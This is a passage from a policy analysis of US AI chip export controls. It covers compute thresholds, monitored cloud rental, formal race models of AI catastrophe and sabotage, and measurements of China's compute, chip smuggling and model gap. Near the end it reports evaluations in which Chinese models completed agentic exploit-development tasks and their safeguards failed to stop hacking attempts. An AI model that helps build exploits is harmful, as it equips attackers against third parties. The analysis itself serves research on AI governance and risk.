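| **EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP** | 10 per cent below it, so no presumption of high-impact capabilities | The same | The same |
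| **US and state texts, 10²⁶ FLOP** | Far below it, so no duties for frontier models | The same | The same |
| **Cloud reporting, as proposed in 2024** | No report | No report if the company uses its own chips | A report if the provider is American and the model meets the definition |

The export controls treat the three users differently, but the compute thresholds apply equally to all of them and impose no special duties for this run. If the run used 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross the EU AI Act's threshold, so all three developers would face additional duties if they offered the model in Europe. The Act also counts compute used to refine a model before release, so the original run could cross the threshold without any more text. The original run would need 11 times as much compute to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

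A compute threshold counts the total number of operations, while the November rule limits how fast a data centre could perform them. At 16 bits per number, 12 million units correspond to a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A Chinese subsidiary that rented exactly that much capacity and ran it at 40 per cent of peak could finish the example run in about 347 days without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24.

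Stretching a training run from 26 days to nearly a year matters a great deal in a competition where the compute behind frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. It matters less to someone who fears the model itself, because the developer still gets it. The 90-day period has a similar weakness for safety, since a subsidiary already renting 10,000 chips in Malaysia on 19 November could have completed the run three times before the deadline.

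### Enforcement and fit

Actor-based rules are easier to administer than use-based rules. A supplier can usually find out where a company is headquartered before shipping anything, and the location seldom changes during a training run. Nobody needs to see the customer's code or data. Front companies and complicated ownership make customers harder to identify, but sanctions and money-laundering investigators have long experience with both.

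An official applying an activity-based rule needs to know what the chips are doing, and a cloud provider's ordinary records do not show this. In the example, the bill would show 10,000 chips for 26 days, or about 6.3 million chip-hours. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer crossed the European threshold only if it achieved more than about 44 per cent of the peak. The bill would be the same if the developer had achieved 40 per cent and stayed below the threshold, or if a company had trained nothing and spent the 26 days serving an existing model to customers.

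Providers can learn more by measuring how heavily the chips are used and how much data passes between them, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips in constant communication. But a developer could divide its work among several providers so that none of them would see all of it. For now, legal compute thresholds depend heavily on what developers declare about their own models. Self-reporting may be adequate for a company that could lose its reputation and European customers, but it is much less adequate for a weapons laboratory.

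Even a precise count of FLOP would not show whether a model is dangerous. The example run could produce a translation system or a model that helps novices make a virus, and it falls below the general thresholds either way. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models to try to address this, but inspectors can apply such a threshold only if they know what data the developer used as well as how much compute.

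For the safety rationale, an activity-based rule is less flawed than the headquarters test. Better monitoring would bring the rule closer to what the rationale requires. Better detection of front companies would make the headquarters test more accurate at identifying Chinese developers, but the test would still not apply to a reckless American developer, because it was never meant to. For the national-security rationale, the ranking is nearly reversed. A Chinese developer that passed every safety test would comply with an activity-based rule while building the capability that Washington wants to deny it.

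### Renting instead of selling

A hybrid of the two approaches would stop certain buyers from acquiring chips but let them use chips in monitored data centres abroad. The provider would keep the hardware, check who the customer was and record how much compute it used. If the customer broke the terms, the provider could cut off its access, which a seller cannot do after delivering the chips.

The export regulations already contain a partial model for this. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the bureau can vet a foreign data centre in advance, including its security and its customers. Suppliers may then ship chips to it without a licence for each order. The programme speeds up supply to trusted data centres. It was not designed to serve customers whom BIS would refuse to sell to, but the bureau could adapt the vetting for that purpose. Under the November rule's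 case-by-case review, officials could also approve remote access on condition that someone monitors it.

In the example, the Malaysian subsidiary might declare that it planned to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider would compare that figure with its own measurements and stop the run if the two diverged. To find out whether the data contained virus genomes, the provider would have to look further into the customer's work, and the customer would reasonably worry about its trade secrets.

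The arrangement fits the three rationales to different degrees. It fits the commercial rationale because American firms earn revenue and keep a dependent customer. It helps with safety because the training run can be observed, which would not be possible if the chips were in China. It helps least with national security, because the customer can copy the finished model home and run it on comparatively few chips, and cutting off access later doesn't bring the model back.

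Buyers may also find the offer condescending. A government that has been refused chips would be told that its companies may use them only under the supervision of a foreign provider, which can monitor their work and cut off access. The practical objections are at least as serious. The provider may be a competitor, its government may demand the records, and a diplomatic dispute could interrupt a training run on which the customer has already spent millions of dollars. These are good reasons for a country to build its own chips even if renting is cheaper.

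Megaspeed's business shows that large Chinese companies will rent compute abroad when they cannot buy the best chips. It is poor evidence that they would accept monitoring, since nothing suggests that Megaspeed inspected their training runs for the US government. The Chinese government might also refuse an arrangement that the companies would tolerate. If the United States imposed the same monitoring on every developer above a compute threshold, including American ones, the arrangement would be less insulting and would fit the safety rationale much better. Chinese customers would still depend on a service that the US government could end.

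## What formal models say about denying compute to a rival

Whether withholding chips from China makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how both countries respond. Researchers have tried to work out the effect with mathematical models of races, though nearly all the numbers in these models are illustrative.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, widely cited model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how safe to be, from *s* = 0 (no precautions) to *s* = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

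Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much it minds another team winning. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

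*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the top team. They assume that all teams have the same level of enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's level, because the follower decides whether to undercut.

### What chip denial changes

American officials want export controls to widen the lead, Δ, but the controls may also raise China's enmity. The table shows how much the rise in enmity matters if the United States starts with a lead of 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5.

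| | Lead, Δ | Enmity, *e* | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before denial** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| **Denial widens the lead only** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| **Denial widens the lead and raises enmity** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

In general, denial makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. In the last row, the lead grows by 50 per cent and enmity by 80 per cent, so the leader has to be less careful than before, despite being further ahead. Denial would have helped only if enmity had stayed below 0.75. Once the lead is as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe without losing the race, so a wider lead does not make the race safer.

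Denying China compute could raise enmity by causing resentment and by changing what China expects to happen if it loses. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks, will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". A Chinese official who thought Washington was withholding chips to secure such a dynasty for the United States would put enmity, *e*, close to 1.

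But the model's case against denial is weaker if Beijing already felt that way before 2022 than if relations were tolerable. Armstrong and colleagues cap *e* at 1, so if it was already 0.9, it could rise by at most about 11 per cent. Any proportionally larger increase in the lead would then make the race safer.

### Laggards who cut corners

In the two-team example, the better-placed team always wins, so the follower never causes a disaster itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the follower risk a disaster for a chance of winning. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period either can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying the most powerful version available gives a state its best chance of winning but also carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both. Each state would rather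 lose than suffer that disaster.

The laggard's choice depends on its enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its inferior technology, which is the chance that deploying it ends the race in victory or disaster. If this product is very low, neither state deploys until the technology is safe. In a middle range, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a clear gap is safer than a tie. Above a threshold, the laggard deploys early, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. The paper proves this for a limited range of risks and rates of progress, and its numerical calculations suggest the pattern is more general.

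Chip denial would probably lower the laggard's effectiveness and raise its enmity. Suppose the laggard gambles when the product of the two exceeds 0.12, and that enmity starts at 0.5 and effectiveness at 20 per cent, for a product of 0.10. If denial cuts effectiveness to 15 per cent but raises enmity to 0.9, the product rises to 0.135 and the laggard starts to gamble. If a harsher denial cut effectiveness to 12 per cent, with enmity still at 0.9, the product would be 0.108 and the laggard would wait. On this account, the most dangerous policy is a leaky one that angers a rival but leaves it enough compute to gamble.

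The leader may respond by deploying early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that anyone should deliberately widen or narrow the gap. Reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence about how laggards behave. The experiment paired 338 people in a repeated game. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps a round instead of one, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind tended to choose it more often. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after the data had failed to support their two pre-registered hypotheses, and it was statistically significant in only one of their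 two fullest analyses. An opponent's previous unsafe move predicted unsafe choices more reliably. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Whether a lead buys time

Supporters of denial argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and work on safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests this most directly, using starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the follower is six months behind, and AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. If both countries race through that period, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent.

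The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. At constant research speed, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

In the full simulation, where research speeds up over time, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan models chip denial as a cut in the follower's own research or in its growth, and better protection of algorithms as a cut in copying.

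| Change to the follower | Months to catch up | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 12.0 | 29% |
| **Growth of research capacity halved** | 13.3 | 24% |
| **Own research speed cut by a quarter** | 13.5 | 24% |
| **Copying from the leader halved** | 14.9 | 18% |

In this model, a lead gives the leader more time, but extra denial adds only about six weeks. Pausing cuts the risk from 80 to 29 per cent, and denial lowers it by another five percentage points. The figures in the last column hold only if the leader actually pauses and keeps doing safety research.

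The modest changes in the table may still understate what denial has achieved overall, because the six-month lag could partly reflect controls already in place. Gan also considers a follower that copies nothing but has as much research capacity as the leader. It too starts six months behind, and it catches up in 4.4 months. Keeping a rival's compute far below the leader's could therefore matter more than the table suggests.

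In the model, denying compute to the follower could also either help or undermine an agreement to pause. If both countries pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, either could use its larger stock to advance faster in secret. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, and in the main example neither country is willing to pay for enough monitoring after month 18.9. Denial helps the agreement last because a weaker follower takes longer to catch up. But if denial also raised the share of control the leader expects to win in an open race from 50 to 55 per cent, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would become unsustainable after month 10.8. Gan holds each country's stakes fixed, so the model does not capture any rise in enmity.

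A leader with time to pause may not use it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own alone), the leader races some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, this more cautious behaviour is the only one when the risk is high, and either can happen at levels in between. The model concerns profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

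*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion for races in which the winner takes nearly everything. In these races, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys or waits. If a rival will deploy regardless, a player that waits gives up the prize without averting the catastrophe. The choice depends mainly on whether a country that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too.

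Each side also has to know what the other is doing in order to respond. Harithas expects China to answer the controls by hiding its progress, which could mean the United States learns of major advances one to two years late. A delay that long could matter, because in Gan's example the follower overtakes a paused leader within 12 months. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

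Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the danger was lowest when no team knew anyone's capabilities, including its own. Teams in their model choose once and cannot react to one another, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint. Gan also cites a 2024 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues that examines how uncertainty about capabilities affects safety choices. Information can either lower or raise the danger, because rivals who learn they are far apart have less reason to hurry, while those who learn they are nearly level have more.

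In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm suspects that its rival might be irrational and never stop racing. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, but with enough trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Denying China compute might damage this kind of trust, because Beijing could find it hard to tell Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead from a policy of never stopping.

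### Fewer developers at the frontier

Another argument for denial is that fewer frontier developers would be easier to coordinate. In the models, crowded races are usually more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team always raises the risk when capabilities are public, because it narrows the average gap between the top two teams.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the risk of catastrophe changes with the number of companies competing for a commercial prize. With two companies, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, the compute share rises to 50 per cent and the risk to 75 per cent, and with four they reach 95 and 81 per cent. If three companies follow a common rule on research, the risk falls to 6 per cent, but the development period lengthens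 from 18 months to 69. In the model, agreement among three companies therefore reduces the risk far more than removing one of them. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of denying China chips.

Cutting each developer's compute has different effects from reducing the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but whether it makes AGI safer when it arrives depends on how many firms are competing. The delay may still be valuable if governments use the extra time.

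Denying compute to small or reckless groups is easier to justify than denying it to a great power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction and argues that controlling them would "substantially limit the capabilities of rogue actors". A terrorist group without chips is unlikely to manage a large training run, and nobody needs an agreement with it. China can build its own chip industry, so partial denial leaves it a competitor, and an agreement would still need its cooperation.

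### Sabotage and Taiwan

A country that expects to lose a race might attack instead of cutting corners. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using this threat to keep the peace. Under what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, each power refrains from seeking dominance through AI because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt, for example with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists attacks on chip supply chains as another possible method, and says stability depends on each side being able to see and disrupt the other's project.

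The two-team model has no option to attack, but one is easy to add. When the leader's safety level *s* is the highest it can sustain, waiting is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is enmity. With the numbers used earlier, that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 before denial. If denial widens the lead without raising enmity, the value of waiting rises to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If enmity also rises to 0.9, the value falls to 0.33 × 0.1, or about 0.03. A follower that valued an attack at 0.1 would therefore do better to wait in the first two cases but to attack in the third.

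The temptation also depends on what the weaker side expects. Stafford and colleagues compare a frustrated laggard to a state that starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. China would have this reason to act soon if it expected the chip gap to keep widening, but it would have a reason to wait if it expected its own factories to catch up.

A blockade or attack that stopped Taiwan's factories from making AI chips would hurt American developers badly. If export controls had already cut off China's supply of those chips, China would lose less by stopping production, and the attack might even narrow the AI gap between China and the United States. Capturing the factories would be much less useful to China than halting them, since they depend on Dutch machines and foreign suppliers.

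This is a serious argument, but it covers only one part of the decision. If it attacked, China would still lose other trade with Taiwan, and the war could bring sanctions or a nuclear exchange. If Chinese leaders considered such a war as bad as an AI disaster, an attack would be worth 0 in the model, less than the 0.03 from waiting. Denial weakens one reason not to attack Taiwan, but an attack may still be unlikely.

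Critics doubt that sabotage would remain a stable deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and note that advances in technology could make deterrence temporary. If the leader were moving its data centres underground, for example, the follower would have to strike before the move was complete or lose the ability to strike. Chip denial could add to the pressure to strike, because a country with few data centres has less to lose from retaliation against them.

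### What the models leave out

The Δ/*e* formula assumes that the leader is as safe as its lead allows. After denial widens the lead to 0.3 with enmity still at 0.5, the lead allows a safety level of 0.6. If the leader chose half that level in order to move faster, its safety would be 0.3, lower than the 0.4 its lead allowed before denial. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) asks whether a short-lived technological lead is worth giving up safety oversight for. A government that removed its safety rules to stay ahead would give up the main benefit the lead was supposed to bring. Whether the United States uses its lead for safety depends on its conduct and can't be determined from a model.

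Most of these models also treat a country as a single developer. With several firms, the leader's safety is limited to the smallest Δ/*e* among its rivals. For example, an American company might be 0.05 ahead of another American company whose enmity is 0.2, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese company whose enmity is 0.5. The Chinese rival alone would limit its safety to 0.4, but the American rival limits it to 0.25. Denying chips to the Chinese company would not raise that limit. Doing so could lower the limit only if Chinese enmity rose so much faster than the lead that Δ/*e* for the Chinese company fell below 0.25.

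The models usually end when one side wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to accept a moratorium, notes in its limitations that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. That would create a second risk of losing control. A careful winner would be safe only if it could persuade or force the loser to stop, and years of denying the loser compute might make persuasion harder.

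Denial may also change how quickly the rival's own chip industry develops. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings commentary arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently, and a CSIS report warning that Chinese firms are redesigning their products to avoid American technology. In Gan's model, a follower that relies more on its own research and less on copying is harder to hold back. If copying supplies 41 per cent of its initial progress instead of 81 per cent, it takes 7.6 months rather than 12 to catch a leader that has stopped, starting from the same six-month lag.

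Harithas expects the effects to come in a different order. He thinks China can combine smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips to match the largest American clusters for now, but will struggle once a single training run needs millions of chips. If he is right, denying compute will widen the lead more later than it does now. If China's industry catches up first, the United States could face a smaller lead and a more hostile rival just as AI becomes most dangerous. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.9, the leader could sustain a safety level of only 0.11.

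## What has been measured in China since the controls began

The race models use illustrative numbers, but researchers can estimate some of the real ones, such as how much compute China has, how much it makes, and how far its best AI models trail the American ones. There is no public register of AI chips, so researchers use customs records, company accounts, court documents and tests of released models.

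### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. The estimate covers chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to customers in mainland China, but not smuggled chips or any that Chinese companies rent abroad. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the unit researchers usually use, by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100.

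Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a newer count, which uses customs records and Chinese production figures to work out which country chips ended up in. By this count, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of roughly 15 per cent for China. These figures come from different methods, so comparing them does not show how quickly China's share has changed.

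Rented compute is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* mainly concludes that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the amount. Its estimates range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling on what Chinese companies could be renting, and is nearly half of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022.

Counting chips instead of compute makes China look much stronger. In CSIS's paper on the race to AGI, Harithas projected 14.3 million AI chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China by the end of 2025, a lead of about three to one. But many of China's chips were H20s and other slowed-down models. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that the five largest American cloud companies alone had about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies together.

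Harithas thinks these national totals matter less than whether China can match the largest American clusters. He expects that it can for now, but the little evidence available is less favourable to China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But Horinger runs on Huawei's chips, and a Chinese company could have a larger cluster of Nvidia chips that outsiders have not found.

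### Huawei's output

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia will make 5.9 million in 2026, and its chips are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

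The 2026 estimate comes mainly from counting memory. The best AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data quickly. China makes little of it, and American controls have restricted imports since December 2024. Epoch AI asked how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Slower, ordinary memory** | 750,000 |
| **Foreign high-bandwidth memory acquired before 2026** | 430,000 |
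| **Chinese high-bandwidth memory** | 240,000 |
| **High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026** | 80,000 |

The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The foreign stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

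Huawei's chips are weaker for training than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. For running finished models, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, if Epoch AI's assumed prices are right.

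### Chips that reached China despite the controls

Nanos and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. How many chips that represents depends on the models involved and on what the power figure covers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts on its own. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips needs very roughly 2,000 watts, counting its share of servers, networking and cooling. These two cases give

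1.5 × 10⁹ ÷ 2,000 = 750,000 chips

and

1.5 × 10⁹ ÷ 700 ≈ 2.1 million chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a lower figure for an earlier date and compares it with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The ranges from all three are 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
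|---|---|---|---|
| **CNAS** | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | Not comparable |
| **ChinaTalk** | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| **Epoch AI** | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| **SemiAnalysis, converted from power** | To late 2026 | 750,000 to 2.1 million | Depends on the mix of chips |

SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year, so it may be consistent with the others. The agreement among the first three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

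Epoch AI struggled most to estimate how much smuggling never becomes public. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers assumed that these represented between 10 and 80 per cent of all diverted chips. A separate Epoch AI analysis of trade data found a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on a single route.

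Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China would be about 3 per cent of the world's total. Adding the 5 per cent that Chinese companies acquired openly brings China's share to about 8 per cent, more than a third of it smuggled. Smugglers clearly get around the controls, but smuggling on this scale leaves China far behind the United States.

### Licensed chips that did not arrive

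After the January 2026 rule made H200 sales possible, American officials cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, so full delivery would have added the compute of about 750,000 H100s, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for 2026.

A US trade official said in July that very few H200s had gone to China and Hong Kong (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Chinese customs was still blocking them in mid-September. Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

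Beijing's decisions now limit the supply of these chips more than Washington's do, so a low count of Nvidia chips in China is no longer a simple measure of what American controls have prevented.

### How far Chinese models trail

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months earlier an American model performed as well as a given Chinese one. Epoch AI found that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

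The US government's measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points stronger solves about 91 per cent.

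The measured gap between Chinese and American models can vary severalfold with the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier by a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, but 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to coding and work as an agent. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work when the best models are close to the maximum on a test.

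| Measure | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, since 2023** | Best at each date | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| **CAISI, spring 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| **CAISI, July 2026** | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| **scaling01, July 2026, Epoch AI's index** | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| **scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index** | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The gap in hacking ability, which matters to both the safety and national-security rationales, has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the leading downloadable models through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread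 of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), treats the two models as similarly capable.

All these comparisons measure past gaps, and a developer six months behind today's frontier may need more or less than six months to reach it. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's overall score 11 months after that model was announced. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so the gap between public models is smaller than the real one.

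### What nobody can observe

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how China would have done without them. They also can't make a good before-and-after comparison, because Epoch AI's record of the model gap starts in 2023, after the controls began. The gap has stayed near seven months, which might mean that the controls did nothing or that China would have caught up without them.

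Compute alone does not explain the gap. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and the compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If a country's best model depended only on its share of compute, China would trail by

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years,

or about 15 months, roughly twice the average observed. This is a crude calculation, since a country can concentrate its chips on a few developers or rent more abroad. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly traced such efforts to Chinese companies, according to scaling01, but nobody knows how much they help.

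Some of the other influences are partly effects of the controls. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies adapted to the scarcity of chips by serving users in larger batches and splitting the work of running a model among different chips. Those methods might have spread anyway because they save money. China began subsidising chipmaking years before the controls, but they gave Beijing another reason to continue. Chinese developers would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even in an open market, because they earn less. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

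The evidence that the controls have had an effect is strongest for chip production. American controls restrict Huawei's access to high-bandwidth memory and its chip manufacturer's access to the machines that print the smallest circuits, and Epoch AI's production estimates follow from those shortages. The evidence is weaker for the amount of compute in use and weakest for AI models.

### Two readings of the same numbers

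Supporters of the controls emphasise Huawei's small output. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Epoch AI also concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete, and expects its chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

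Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI compute in China, after tighter controls on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's official exports. Critics who think the controls helped create a competitor to the United States can point to this change. Epoch AI also describes how the controls could help Huawei improve its chips. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find faults in the software, and Huawei can use what it learns to improve the next generation. This process has not gone far yet, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

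Both readings fit the data because one compares Huawei with Nvidia worldwide and the other compares them inside China. Huawei can nearly double its output and dominate its home market while still making less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The worldwide comparison matters more to the national-security rationale for now. Losing the Chinese market is a serious commercial cost, but China's refusal of the H200 suggests that lifting the controls would no longer win that market back.

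### Whether denial changed how carefully Chinese developers work

These measurements all concern who is ahead. Whether chip scarcity made Chinese developers more careless matters at least as much for the safety rationale, but no published study isolates that effect. Scarcity could encourage a developer to skip tests in order to catch up, as some race models predict, or leave fewer chips for safety research. It could also lead a company that cannot serve many customers itself to publish its model for others to run. Or it could simply delay dangerous capabilities. Researchers have measured the current safeguards on Chinese models, which are weaker than those on the leading American models but not uniformly poor.

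In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits as an agent without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models. It resisted hijacking better than other downloadable models did. Z.ai itself had published no results on safeguards or on security against hijacking. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the American frontier at hacking but that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

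These comparisons are somewhat unequal because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use on its service. The GLM-5.2 test is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded copy, but it may understate how well Z.ai protects its own service. CAISI also has an institutional interest in the result, since NIST, its parent agency, describes CAISI as a key element in advancing American leadership in AI.

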